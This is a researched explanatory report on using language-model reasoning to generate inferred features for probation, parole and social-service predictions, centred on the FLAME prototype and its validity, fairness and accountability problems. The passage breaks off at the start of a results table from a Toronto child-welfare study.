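# Language-model reasoning as a source of features for probation and social-service decisions: validity, fairness and accountability

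## Case decisions, risk scores and where language models enter

Probation departments, parole boards, child-welfare agencies and housing services decide what happens to people largely from files. A file holds criminal records, assessment forms and the free-text case notes that officers and caseworkers write after each contact. For decades many agencies have also used scores that estimate how likely a person is to commit another offence or miss a court date. A newer proposal adds a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. The language model is given a person's file and generates written reasoning, called the rationale, that leads to a conclusion the file does not contain, such as "needs substance abuse treatment". This conclusion is called an inferred feature. An ordinary statistical model, called the downstream model, then uses the inferred feature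 as one input when predicting how the case will end. A wrong inferred feature can change how closely an officer watches someone or whether that person gets a treatment place, and the person may never learn that it existed.

### The decisions

A diversion programme provides supervision and services in the community to people who would otherwise go to jail or prison. *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models* (Li, Shi and Ward, 2024) describes a statewide programme in Illinois that admitted people with minor offences after a risk assessment and screening. Case managers then set each participant's requirements, such as substance use treatment or cognitive-behavioural therapy.

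Probation is a sentence served in the community under conditions. Courts and officers decide how often the person reports, what treatment they attend, and whether they take drug tests or wear an electronic tag. Breaking a condition can lead to custody, so a person with more conditions has more ways to end up there.

A parole board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence outside prison. Risk scores can matter before any hearing. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026), for example, mentions a risk system in Louisiana that deals with reoffending and parole eligibility.

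In child welfare, the first decision comes when someone reports suspected abuse or neglect. A screener must decide whether to open an investigation, using the caller's account and any information the agency already has on the family. A needless investigation is frightening and intrusive, but failing to open a necessary one can leave a child in danger.

Homelessness services usually have far fewer homes than applicants, so they rank applicants, often by a measure of vulnerability. A high score helps an applicant get housing, whereas in probation a high score usually brings closer supervision.

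### Risk and needs instruments

An agency that wants its staff to judge cases consistently can give them a structured instrument with a fixed list of items, a rule for scoring each one, and bands that turn the result into a category. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) is among the most widely used. *The Empirical Status of the Level of Service Inventory*, a 2008 review by Vose, Cullen and Smith, cites an estimate that 900 correctional agencies in North America used some version of the inventory. The LSI-R has 54 items in ten domains. Criminal history has ten items, education and employment together have ten, alcohol and drug problems have nine, and the rest cover matters such as money, housing, family, companions and attitudes.

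A trained practitioner interviews the person for 45 minutes to an hour and scores each item yes or no, or from 0 (very unsatisfactory) to 3 (satisfactory). Each "yes" and each rating of 0 or 1 adds one point. A total of 13 or less means low risk, 24 to 33 moderate and 41 or more high, with intermediate bands between them. The practitioner can override the result. Criminal history is a static factor, since nothing can alter it. Most of the other items are dynamic factors, which treatment might change, so the form guides the choice of services as well as measuring risk. The publisher, MHS, now advises customers to consider a successor, the LS/CMI, whose first section condenses the 54 items into 43.

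COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software. Its developer, Northpointe (2011), described it as a tool to inform placement, supervision and case management, with one main score for general recidivism (any new offending) and another for violent recidivism. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2021), a Florida State University evaluation built on jail records from 2009 and 2010 in Broward County, Florida, gives the fullest account of its daily use. COMPAS has 22 scales in five groups: criminal involvement, relationships and lifestyle, personality and attitudes, family, and social exclusion. About a third of the information comes from official records, and the rest from interviews and from questionnaires the person fills in. The general recidivism score uses much less information, mainly about criminal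 history, criminal associates, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency, according to *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016), which tested the tool on participants in mental health courts.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Broward County used them to guide the supervision of people awaiting trial. Someone with a combined score of five or below reported in person every other month and phoned in weekly. At six or seven, the person reported monthly, phoned twice a week and had several contacts a week with a case management specialist. From eight upwards, the protocol recommended electronic monitoring. A judge made the decision, and the evaluators found it difficult to tell how much the judge relied on the scores. Participants in a 2024 expert roundtable likewise concluded that little is known about how judges in Britain read probation risk assessments, according to notes in the Government Office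 for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026).

*Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* distinguishes three forms of expert opinion. In clinical judgment, the expert considers whatever seems relevant and combines it in any way. Structured professional judgment fixes the list of factors but leaves the weighing to the expert. Actuarial assessment fixes both the factors and their weights, so two assessors who score the items alike get the same score. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* places COMPAS in the actuarial tradition. The LSI-R's point total is also actuarial, although the override allows professional judgment at the end.

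In a meta-analysis, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) found that risk assessment tools outperformed unstructured judgment across populations, settings and outcome measures. Of the 47 studies of the LSI family that Vose and colleagues counted, 81.4% reported a statistically significant relationship between the total score and later recidivism. Statistical significance is a fairly weak standard, because a score can correlate with reoffending across a large sample and still be wrong about many of the individuals in it. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* argues on similar grounds that it is too simple to say structured tools beat clinicians. Clinical predictions of dangerousness lost their standing in the 1970s and 1980s because experts had labelled so many harmless people dangerous, and a general claim of better accuracy does not directly address that type of error.

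When an LSI-R form records a drug problem, a trained assessor has normally interviewed the person, who could explain, deny or correct the information. A language model that infers the same problem from a file does so without such an interview.

### The vocabulary of prediction

A feature is a variable about a person that a prediction model takes as input, such as age, number of prior convictions or employment status. A classifier is a model that assigns each person to a category, such as "likely to complete the programme" or "unlikely to complete the programme". The LSI-R uses fixed weights of one point per item, whereas a classifier learns its weights from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. Developers then measure its performance on test data, which are cases they held back from training, because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data and do worse on new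 cases.

The outcome needs to be defined as carefully as the features. Researchers can't observe reoffending directly, so they use a proxy, a variable that stands in for it. Vose and colleagues found that reincarceration, rearrest and reconviction were all commonly used. These are different events, and they depend partly on what police and courts do. They are also affected by past decisions about the same people, a problem known as decision dependency. For example, someone on electronic monitoring is more likely to be caught breaking a rule than someone who phones in once a week.

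The table uses invented figures for 1,000 people in two groups of 500. A classifier flags some of them as high risk, and a year later a researcher checks who has a new arrest.

| | Everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest (true positives) | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| Flagged, no new arrest (false positives) | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (false negatives) | 100 | 40 | 60 |
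| Not flagged, no new arrest (true negatives) | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Base rate | 30% | 34% | 26% |
| True positive rate | 67% | 76% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 39% | 19% |
| New arrests among the flagged | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New arrests among the rest | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome, here 300 in 1,000. The true positive rate is the share of those 300 whom the classifier flagged, here 200 out of 300. The false positive rate is the share of the other 700 whom it flagged by mistake, here 200 out of 700. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that were correct, here 70%. A rule that flagged nobody would also be right 700 times out of 1,000, so an accuracy figure means little without the base rate.

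A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Suppose the classifier gives every flagged person a 50% chance of a new arrest and everyone else a 17% chance, and these numbers are correct for both groups. It is then well calibrated for each group. Yet among people who had no new arrest, members of group A were about twice as likely as members of group B to be flagged as high risk. This error-rate gap arises because the classifier flags more of group A, and half of the flagged people in either group have no new arrest. An agency could therefore be right that its scores mean the same thing for everyone, while a critic could also be right that group A members who are not arrested again are wrongly flagged more often.

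### Four uses of a language model

A language model could do four quite different things with this invented case note: "Missed Tuesday. Says the late bus has stopped and his warehouse shift ends at seven. Seemed flat."

The simplest use of a language model is to extract a stated fact from a case note and put it in a field, such as whether the person is employed or how many appointments they missed. Anyone can check the entry by finding the words in the note.

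Summarising condenses this note and perhaps fifty others into a paragraph. The main danger is omission. If a summary mentions the missed appointment but leaves out the bus, every word may be accurate, yet the next officer will think worse of the man than the notes justify.

A model that infers features goes beyond the record. It might conclude from "seemed flat" and a missed appointment that the man needs mental health treatment, but someone would have to assess him to confirm this. Li and colleagues call their version of an inferred feature a latent feature, and define it as an attribute that the dataset does not directly record but that correlates with both the recorded features and the outcome. Much of the difficulty with inferred features arises because a feature can meet this definition and improve a prediction without being true of the person.

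In the last use, the language model produces the risk score itself, with no downstream model. Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, gave ten synthetic case reports to three criminologists and to the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini current in September 2024, all since superseded. On a scale from 1 to 5, the language models averaged 3.4 and the criminologists 2.8. The models' scores agreed more closely with one another than the criminologists' did. The models also put more weight on history, while the criminologists put more on recent improvement. Because the people in the reports did not exist, nobody can know which scores were more accurate.

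Results for one use of a language model are weak evidence about another. A low error rate in transcription is no evidence that the same model can judge who needs treatment. Farber's finding that models assign high scores does not show that features inferred by a model would also raise a downstream classifier's scores.

### What agencies use in late 2026

The use of AI in probation is best documented in England and Wales. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), which HM Inspectorate of Probation published in July, describes the Probation Service's use of AI as limited and administrative. The case management system, nDelius, has a search function based on a language model, which finds relevant case notes even when their wording or spelling differs from the query. Staff have also piloted two general assistants, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT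 Enterprise. The largest deployment is Justice Transcribe, which transcribes and summarises meetings between officers and the people they supervise. It summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and early June 2026 and reportedly halved note-taking time. It reached all probation officers in February and March 2026, and the National Audit Office estimates that it could save 450,000 staff hours a year, according to *England*, an October report in Scottish Legal News on the auditors' case study.

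None of these tools infers features for a prediction model, but they change the files from which features might later be inferred. Those files now include text that began as a machine's summary of a conversation.

Risk assessment in the service still uses OASys, introduced in 2002, or its successor, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths, which was due to replace it during 2026. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues class OASys as a structured actuarial framework, not as AI. The new system also draws on actuarial reoffending data, though the Ministry of Justice is expected to build further AI on top of it. Other plans that go well beyond transcription are still at the proposal stage. The Independent Sentencing Review of 2025 put forward AI-enabled tools that would analyse behaviour and compliance history to assess who is suitable for a community sentence, and an assistant that would write rehabilitation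 plans and predict breaches.

In the most recent American case, Michigan's corrections department launched a pilot of a new prisoner classification system on 1 December 2026 (Daily Press, *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence*, 2026). The system helps set a prisoner's security level, which governs movement, supervision and access to some programmes. The department developed it with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation, and expects predictions of future violence to become about 30% more accurate, though its announcement does not explain the figure. Cartwright points out that Recidiviz describes its wider platform as using AI, while the state refers only to "evidence-based and historical data" and does not call the classification tool AI. The public accounts do not mention a language model, so the pilot belongs with the statistical instruments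 unless Michigan discloses more.

Direct scoring by language models appears in research such as Farber's. Inferred features are also at the research stage, and the Illinois prototype is the fullest published example. No agency is publicly known to use inferred features in decisions about supervision, services or housing, but undisclosed use is possible. Michigan has not published the list of inputs to its tool, and a vendor could add an inferred feature to an existing product without announcing it.

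## How a written rationale becomes a feature

Li and colleagues call their Illinois prototype FLAME, short for Faithful Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement. It starts from a table of coded fields, not case notes, about adults admitted to the diversion programme. The fields include education, housing, marital status, criminal history, risk scores and who referred the person. The researchers wanted to predict each participant's outcome: completed, revoked (the person committed a new crime while on the programme), not completed, or other. FLAME uses language models to turn each row into a written description and infer from it what help the person needs, then adds the inferences to the table as new columns.

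### The chain from record to prediction

Li and colleagues write the reasoning as a chain:

X → (P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₘ) → (O₁ ∧ O₂ ∧ … ∧ Oₗ) → Z

X is the recorded data. Each P is a statement that puts part of the record into words, such as "the client is single". Each O is an intermediate conclusion that later steps depend on. Z is the inferred feature, and the symbol ∧ means "and". The downstream model then predicts the outcome, Y, from X and Z instead of X alone.

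The arrows stand for rules. Under one rule in the paper's example, a client who has unstable employment and left school before tenth grade has low socioeconomic status. The notation comes from propositional logic, where a conclusion must be true if the premises and the rule are true. FLAME has no component that enforces this. A language model writes a paragraph that follows the same order, and in the example it writes only that work and schooling "likely contribute to" low socioeconomic status, but the downstream model receives the final labels without the "likely".

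The paper also expresses the inferred feature as Z = g(X), which means FLAME computes it from the recorded features. Z therefore can't contain new observations of the person. Two people with identical rows should get the same Z, apart from random variation in the language model's output. FLAME can still add outside knowledge, such as statistics about a neighbourhood, case managers' rules of thumb, and general associations that the language model learned from its training text. It may also rearrange the record into a form that a classifier can learn from more easily, which helps when there are few past cases.

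### From 40 rationales to 3,000

Li and colleagues used FLAME for two tasks on the Illinois data. In the first, they hid each person's recorded risk level and had FLAME infer it, so they could compare the answer with the record. In the second, FLAME inferred "supports likely needed", which the data do not contain. The procedure was nearly the same for both.

It begins with a profile. GPT-4 receives a client's fields and some public data about the area where the client lives. The prompt asks for a paragraph that covers all the recorded information, describes the area, infers the client's socioeconomic status and infers the challenges the client might face. Recorded facts and guesses end up side by side in the same prose, and the later prompts simply present the whole text as the client's profile. The public data are there for a good reason. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to describe 50 zip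 codes from memory, it gave false information for 17 of them. (Their counts of correct, false and undetermined answers add up to 55, so the exact rate is unclear.)

Next, people write 40 baseline rationales, each setting out the reasoning from one client's record to a conclusion. They also draft a prompt and try it on a few cases. When the language model gets a case wrong, they show it the right answer and let it revise the prompt. They repeat this until the model gives the desired output on all of those cases.

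Accounts differ on who wrote the 40 texts. The 2024 paper describes the researchers formulating them and, for the risk task, mentions human input and a codebook from their partner organisation. Chicago Booth Review's *Can a Machine-Learning Model Reason Like an Expert?* (2025), an article from Ward's business school, describes them as an experienced case manager's deductions. A later conference version, Li, Shi and Ward's *Enhancing Predictive Model Learning via Domain-Knowledge Augmented Latent Feature Mining* (2026), credits "domain experts". Authorship matters because everything afterwards is modelled on these texts, so if they reflect one case manager's habits, FLAME will apply those habits to every client in the state.

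A language model then expands the 40 rationales into 3,000. Each prompt contains one human rationale to imitate and the features of a real client. For the risk task, the prompt also includes the client's recorded risk score, and the model writes reasons that lead to that score. The supports task has no recorded answer, so the model has to produce both the reasons and the conclusion. People and automatic keyword checks remove poor examples. The figure of 3,000 comes from the 2024 paper for the risk task and from the 2026 version for the supports task.

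The researchers used the 3,000 rationales to fine-tune a smaller model, meaning they continued its training on these examples until it produced similar text. For the risk task they fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3.5 did better, so they used only that model for the supports task. Each GPT-3.5 fine-tuning job took about two hours.

Finally, the fine-tuned model infers Z for each new client from the client's profile. In the supports task, Z consists of three columns, Support_1, Support_2 and Support_3, each containing a programme name. An ordinary classifier, such as logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees, takes these columns along with the original fields. Li and colleagues report that the classifier predicted outcomes better with the new columns than without them.

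### One client and ten programmes

FLAME breaks the supports task into three prompts. The model first lists the client's main challenges, then ranks them by urgency and long-term effect on the client's return to society. In the third prompt, it receives a list of ten programmes and chooses the three that would help most. Its answer has to follow a template that covers all ten, with a sentence on the kind of client each one suits.

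Li and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical client, a single white man of 28 who works part-time, left school before tenth grade and rents his home in a high-crime area. He committed a property offence, his primary drug is heroin, and an assessor has rated him high risk. From this record, FLAME infers low socioeconomic status, a lack of long-term social support and three challenges: financial difficulty, substance abuse and a mental health issue. It then infers that he needs education, substance abuse treatment and community service.

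The table applies the template's own criteria to this client.

| Programme | Recommended for | Does he qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking for a Change (a cognitive-behavioural course) | Relatively high assessed risk | Yes |
| Employment | Unstable employment | Yes, if part-time work counts |
| Education | No high school diploma or equivalent | Yes (selected) |
| Positive Peer Mentoring | Living in a high-crime area | Yes |
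| Community Service | Property or drug-related offences | Yes (selected) |
| Mental Health Treatment | History of substance abuse, or unstable living conditions | Yes |
| Anger Management | Aggressive behaviour, or property-related offences | Yes |
| Substance Abuse Treatment | Drug-related offences or primary drug use | Yes (selected) |
| Domestic Violence Counselling | Involvement in violent incidents | No |
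| Sex Offender Counselling | Sex-related offences | No |

He qualifies for eight of the ten programmes, so the written criteria rule out only two. Most of the choice depends on how the language model weighs his challenges, which is hard to follow in the example. Financial difficulty comes first on his list of challenges, yet the employment programme is not among the three chosen.

The rationale also gives different reasons from the template. It recommends community service because the client is single and may lack a broad support network, whereas the template ties community service to the type of offence. It recommends substance abuse treatment as "crucial for individuals from lower socioeconomic backgrounds", although his recorded heroin use is a much more direct reason. His record contains nothing about mental health. The researchers made up this client to explain the method, so the example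 doesn't show how often the fine-tuned model reasons like this, but they chose it to show the method working properly.

The third prompt asks for exactly three programmes whatever the client's circumstances, so the resulting feature can't show that someone needs only one, or none. Li and colleagues also call the same columns "supports likely needed" in one place and "program requirements" in another. The two can differ, since a case manager might require a programme that a client doesn't need, or leave out a needed one because it has no free places.

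### Why infer needs at all?

Li and colleagues give several reasons for this design, the first being that the records contain little information. In their data, 97% of participants in DuPage County are recorded as single, married or divorced, compared with only 17% in Will County, where the rest are listed as "not available" or "other". Classifiers perform poorly when they have few fields and those fields are only weakly related to the outcome.

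The researchers also point out that factors such as community support and psychological profile can affect outcomes, but collecting such sensitive data raises ethical concerns. Experienced case managers infer these factors from what they already know, and FLAME is meant to do the same for far more people. Inference doesn't clearly resolve the ethical concerns, because guessing at a man's mental health and storing the guess isn't obviously less intrusive than asking him about it.

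Another, simpler option for "supports likely needed" is to add a field recording what each participant must do, which case managers on the Illinois programme already decide. This wouldn't help with past cases, where inference may be the only choice, but it would give future models a recorded variable with a clear meaning.

The last reason is interpretability. Older methods for finding hidden variables, such as autoencoders (neural networks that compress data into a few numbers), produce features with no plain meaning. A column that contains "substance abuse treatment" is much easier to discuss, and it comes with a paragraph of reasons. How much this helps depends on whether those reasons actually produced the conclusion.

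### Designs that stay closer to the evidence

Other researchers have built features from descriptions of a person or from the person's own speech or writing. In *Exploring Probation and Parole Records Using Natural Language Processing*, Elyazori, Thurman and colleagues (2023) studied the supervision conditions of more than 3,000 people in a mid-Atlantic state. The agency had 120 codes for conditions, but several were catch-alls such as "Other", and for those the officer typed the actual condition in a note, such as "Defendant not to drive". About 48% of the records made sense only with the note.

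The researchers defined 66 categories, and three people with backgrounds in criminology and policy labelled the notes by hand. The researchers then trained several models to do the same. The best was T5, an older and fairly small language model, which answered a separate yes/no question for each category. Its F1 score on test data was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. T5 scored at least 0.97 on conditions with predictable wording, such as driving restrictions, and 0.82 or lower on drug and alcohol conditions, where there were 18 similar categories and officers used shorthand like "ALC PGM".

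These figures are interpretable because a person can look up the right answer for each note. A drug treatment label in Elyazori and colleagues' data means that someone imposed treatment as a condition, while the same label in FLAME's data means that a language model predicted the client would benefit from treatment. An analyst who merged the two datasets might miss this difference.

*The Accuracy Trap* (2026) describes a similar design used in child-welfare research, in which a language model reads a case note and one goal from the family's service plan, then labels whether the note documents progress towards that goal. This takes more judgment than spotting a driving ban, but a second reader can still check the label against the note. Simple rules can sometimes extract features without a language model. In *Incorporating Legal Logic into Deep Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025)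 used text-matching rules to find 33 legally relevant elements in Chinese court judgments, such as whether the defendant had compensated the victim, then trained a model to predict who would get probation.

Parole testimony calls for more interpretation. Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings*, transcribed 1,659 hearings from Nevada and Kentucky. For each hearing, they gave GPT-4.1 everything the candidate had said and asked it to summarise the speech and then rate the candidate's remorse out of 10. Further prompts covered requests for forgiveness, self-serving regret, evasive language, distancing from the crime, and how fluent and coherent the candidate was. They used the ratings in a logistic regression to predict whether the board would grant parole. An extra point for remorse was associated with a rise of about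 four percentage points in the probability of parole.

Remorse is an inferred feature in the same sense as FLAME's needs, and the summary serves as a short rationale. But here the model bases its rating on the candidate's own words, which other people can read and judge for themselves. Five research assistants did this for 40 hearings, half of which GPT-4.1 had rated high on remorse and half low, and their majority verdict matched the model's on 39. For evasiveness, it matched on 34 of 38. This is good evidence that the model can tell high from low, but it doesn't test whether a 6 differs from a 7, and the regression treats every one-point step as equal.

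The outcome in this study is also the board's decision. A remorse score therefore helps predict whether a parole board will be persuaded, but it may be little help in predicting how the person will behave after release. Büschken and colleagues acknowledge that their coherence score may partly reflect education, class, race or gender. They recommend using such tools to study patterns across many hearings and oppose using them to replace existing procedures for assessing parole candidates.

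Text can be turned into features without any written reasoning. Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, studied more than 200,000 short messages that residents of low-security correctional facilities had sent one another as part of their therapy. A language model converted the messages into long lists of numbers, which served as features, although nobody can say what any one of those numbers means. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Facts known at entry gave an AUC only slightly above 0.5, and the messages raised it to between 0.70 and 0.72.

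The messages helped because they were new evidence about each resident. A language model that sees only the standard fields adds much less. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested this on a sentencing dataset and found that a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to what the recorded variables already explained. Those variables were poor predictors, so the model had little useful information. Neither study tested inferred needs, but both suggest that an agency may gain more from better evidence about people than from more reasoning about the same few fields.

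### What newer models change

The version of FLAME that Li and colleagues published in March 2026 still uses GPT-3.5. It adds ratings of the rationales by criminal justice experts and now describes the inferred features as "causally related" to the outcome. Its formal definition still requires only a correlation, and its experiments measure prediction, so no new evidence supports the stronger wording.

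A team that rebuilt FLAME today could probably skip much of the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues needed it because prompts alone gave worse results with the models they had, but Büschken and colleagues got usable ratings from GPT-4.1 with prompts alone. The choice of model still matters. In *LATTEArena* (2026), a comparison of methods that use language models to create features from tables, the reasoning model o4-mini produced the largest improvement, at a token cost 80% higher than GPT-4o's. A small Llama model often failed to follow the required format.

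Newer methods also automate the part that FLAME left to people. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) have GPT-5.4 write about 90 feature definitions at a time. Each has a name, a short list of allowed values and a description of when each value applies. A cheaper model labels every text using these definitions, and an ordinary classifier tests which new features improve its predictions. GPT-5.4 then receives pairs of cases that the classifier ranked in the wrong order and proposes features that would separate them.

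Barlier and Skrlj tested this system on fundraising projects, book reviews and programming questions, so its performance on case notes is unknown. It would have one clear advantage over FLAME for probation, because its definitions are fixed in advance and a caseworker could label the same notes independently and count the disagreements. It would also have a new weakness, because it keeps whichever features improve prediction and no expert decides whether they are sensible or fair to record about a person.

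In medicine, *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) adds a checking stage. One language-model agent proposes features, another extracts them from doctors' notes, and a third compares a sample of the values with the notes and decides whether to keep, redo or drop each feature. These features predicted prostate cancer recurrence almost as well as features specialists had prepared by hand, with an AUC of 0.761 against 0.771. But only 11 of the 147 patients had a recurrence, too few to establish that the two sets of features are equally good.

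Some recent systems resemble FLAME more closely because they also create information about people from structured fields. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model name a variable missing from a dataset and then fill in a value for every individual. It does this to estimate treatment effects, and the model receives the outcome as input when it generates the variable, so the same procedure could not predict an outcome that is still unknown. *LLM-Augmented and Fair Machine Learning Framework for University Admission Prediction* (2025) goes further than FLAME's profiles by generating personal statements that the applicants never wrote. It then has GPT-4 score the statements for likelihood of admission and uses the score as a feature.

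Other researchers have dropped the separate feature. *TLRD* (2026) and *ReSS* (2026) both train a language model to read a row of data and produce a prediction with its reasons, so the risk score comes directly from the language model. There is still a practical case for keeping an ordinary classifier as the final step, because *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) found that prompted language models did worse than decades-old methods on simple tables of numbers.

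*LLATAS* keeps the classifier but removes the language model from everyday use. It trains one model with written reasoning as extra features, then trains a second, simpler model to imitate the first from the original fields alone. On disease prediction tasks, this cut error rates by about a fifth. The second model would be cheap for a probation office to run, and officers could get predictions without sending client data to a language model. But the language model's inferences would still shape those predictions, and a client who asked what the system had assumed about him would find no rationale and no "needs treatment" column to dispute.

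## Intermediate inferences that nobody checks

FLAME infers that the hypothetical client in Li and colleagues' paper lacks social support because he is single, uses heroin and lives in a high-crime area. His record contains nothing about his parents, siblings or friends. If he had a sister who drove him to every appointment, the inference would be false even if every recorded fact about him were correct.

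This kind of mistake is hard to catch because it occurs in the middle of the rationale. The downstream model receives only the names of the three chosen programmes, so nobody tests "lacks social support" against an outcome. The Illinois data also have no field for social support against which a researcher could check the inference.

### A generalisation treated as a rule

In Li and colleagues' notation, a rule's conclusion "is True" for any client who meets its conditions. That is safe when the conclusion follows from the meaning of the words, as when a client of 28 counts as an adult. But "single people lack social support" can be true only on average, and even if it is, many single people have plenty of support and some married people have none.

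The researchers' own data suggest how often the rule could fail. In DuPage County, 86.4% of participants are single and 62.3% live with a friend or relative, so at least 48.7% must be in both groups. Living with relatives is more direct evidence of support than marital status, though it doesn't guarantee support, and some families make a person's situation worse. FLAME's profiles include housing, so the language model could use it, but the method doesn't require it to.

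The prompt for inferring risk levels has a similar problem. It includes an instruction to raise the score if the client is dissatisfied with their marital situation or is "a social isolate". Both criteria match items on the LSI-R, but FLAME's model has no interview to use. The fields that Li and colleagues describe include marital status but not how the client feels about it, so the model has to skip the marital item or guess.

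The same prompt adds 0.3 points if the client is under 16, even though the dataset covers only adults. The LSI-R item is about whether the person was *arrested* before the age of 16, so someone probably garbled it when turning it into an instruction. No adult can meet the condition, so the error does little direct harm, but it leaves the model without a question about early arrests. Anyone reviewing the steps one at a time would probably have noticed it.

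### How errors add up

Suppose a rationale has four steps, each step is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. The probability that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so roughly one client in three would have at least one false statement in their rationale. With eight steps, more than half would.

Errors at different steps are not independent, because all the steps draw on the same profile and later steps build on earlier ones. If FLAME wrongly infers that a man has low socioeconomic status, it will probably also list financial difficulty among his challenges. Depending on how the errors are related, four steps that are each 90% reliable could all be right for anywhere from 60% to 90% of clients. The share is 60% if no client has more than one error, and 90% if the errors always occur together, in which case one client in ten has a rationale that is wrong at every step.

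Errors are also correlated across clients. A language model that infers that single people are isolated will do so throughout the caseload, and will repeatedly be wrong about those with close families. A supervisor who reads ten of these rationales may see the same plausible sentence ten times, with nothing in the files to contradict it.

A wrong intermediate inference can still lead to a correct conclusion. FLAME links its example client's drug treatment to low socioeconomic status, but he uses heroin, so he might need treatment even if he had a comfortable income.

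Suppose the final answer is yes or no, and a rationale containing an error still reaches the right answer half the time. With the four independent steps above, the final answer would be right about 83% of the time, but around a fifth of those right answers would rest on at least one false step. Someone who checked only the final answers would miss all of these false steps.

FLAME's training data are vulnerable to this problem because a language model wrote the synthetic rationales for the risk task to fit scores it already had. Each rationale's conclusion therefore matches the record even if its reasons are false, and the fine-tuned model learns from both the reasons and the conclusion.

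Longer rationales are not always worse. Li and colleagues varied the number of reasoning steps in GPT-4's prompts for the risk task and got the best results with the most steps. Dividing a task into simpler parts can make each part more reliable, which may outweigh the disadvantage of having more of them. However, their test scored only the final risk level, so the intermediate statements could have been false even in the best version. The test also did not show whether the model used those statements to reach its answer.

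### What FLAME's checks measured

Li and colleagues evaluated the text that FLAME produced by measuring keyword coverage. For the profiles, they treated each recorded value as a keyword and found that an average of 98% appeared in the text. For the rationales, the critical keywords were terms such as age, gender, employment and education, and both fine-tuned models covered 100% of them. They concluded that the text represented all the necessary information accurately.

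Keyword coverage tests whether a rationale mentions a fact, so a rationale could get every inference wrong and still score 100%. These two invented sentences about the same client cover the same keywords but lead to opposite conclusions: "He is single and works part-time, so he has little support" and "He is single and works part-time, so he has time to spend with his family."

The perfect score for rationales is mainly evidence that the fine-tuned models followed the response template. The template for the risk task already has headings for employment, education, age and gender, so a model that fills it in will nearly always use those words. The 98% for profiles is more informative, because it suggests that GPT-4 rarely left out a recorded fact. But if each client had 15 recorded fields, one would be missing from about every third profile.

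The researchers did check GPT-4's statements in their zip code test. They asked it for each area's median income, poverty rate, education level and employment rate in 2022, then compared the answers with census data. They counted 33 answers as correct, 17 as false and 5 as undetermined. The share of false answers was therefore 34% if there were 50 zip codes and 31% if there were 55.

One of the false answers was about Cicero, Indiana:

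| | GPT-4's answer | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Median household income | $200,000 | $72,280 |
| Poverty rate | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Education | Nearly 90% of adults hold a master's degree or higher | 34% hold a bachelor's degree or higher |
| Employment rate | 99.9% | 64% |

GPT-4 attributed the town's wealth to technology start-ups and luxury housing, and ended by advising the reader to consult local sources for precise statistics. Its answer about central Boston, which the researchers marked as correct, ended with the same advice, and a reader could not have told the two answers apart by their tone.

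Li and colleagues also marked leniently, accepting an answer if its overall conclusion was right, even when the individual numbers were imprecise. Their three published examples come from Massachusetts, Indiana and Alaska, so they give little idea of how accurate GPT-4 was about the Illinois neighbourhoods where the programme's clients live.

The public data in FLAME's prompt avoid most of this problem, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. But accurate data about an area don't describe an individual client. Cicero's poverty rate is 12.3%, so nearly nine in ten residents are not poor, and a language model can't determine from census data whether a particular client is poor.

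In 2024, Li and colleagues wrote that they were hiring people to verify the model's reasoning, and their 2026 version includes ratings by criminal justice experts. Expert ratings improve on keyword counts, but an expert who sees only the record can judge whether an inference is plausible, not whether it is true. To find out whether the client has support, someone has to ask him or the people who know him.

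### A test on real case notes

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of a language model's judgments about casework. The researchers worked with a child-welfare agency in Toronto that was worried about keeping some families under supervision for too long and wanted to know whether software could track a family's progress by reading the case notes.

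Each family's service plan lists activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger. Caseworkers write a note about every visit, call or email. The dataset held 52,748 notes on 720 families whose cases closed by June 2025. The cases lasted 275 days on average, and the longest lasted 840.

The researchers used Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, because they could run it on their own computers without sending confidential notes to an outside company. The prompt instructed the model to summarise a note, then answer yes or no to whether the summary indicated that someone was working on or completing a given activity. The model based its answer on this intermediate summary, so anything the summary left out could not affect the answer.

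For the test, the researchers picked 100 cases at random, 25 from each of four bands of case length. Moon read and hand-labelled every note in those cases, about 6,000 notes, and consulted two colleagues from the agency about ambiguous ones. (The paper gives the total as 6,031, but its figures for the four bands add up to 6,035.) The researchers then compared the model's answers with these labels.

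| Length of case | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
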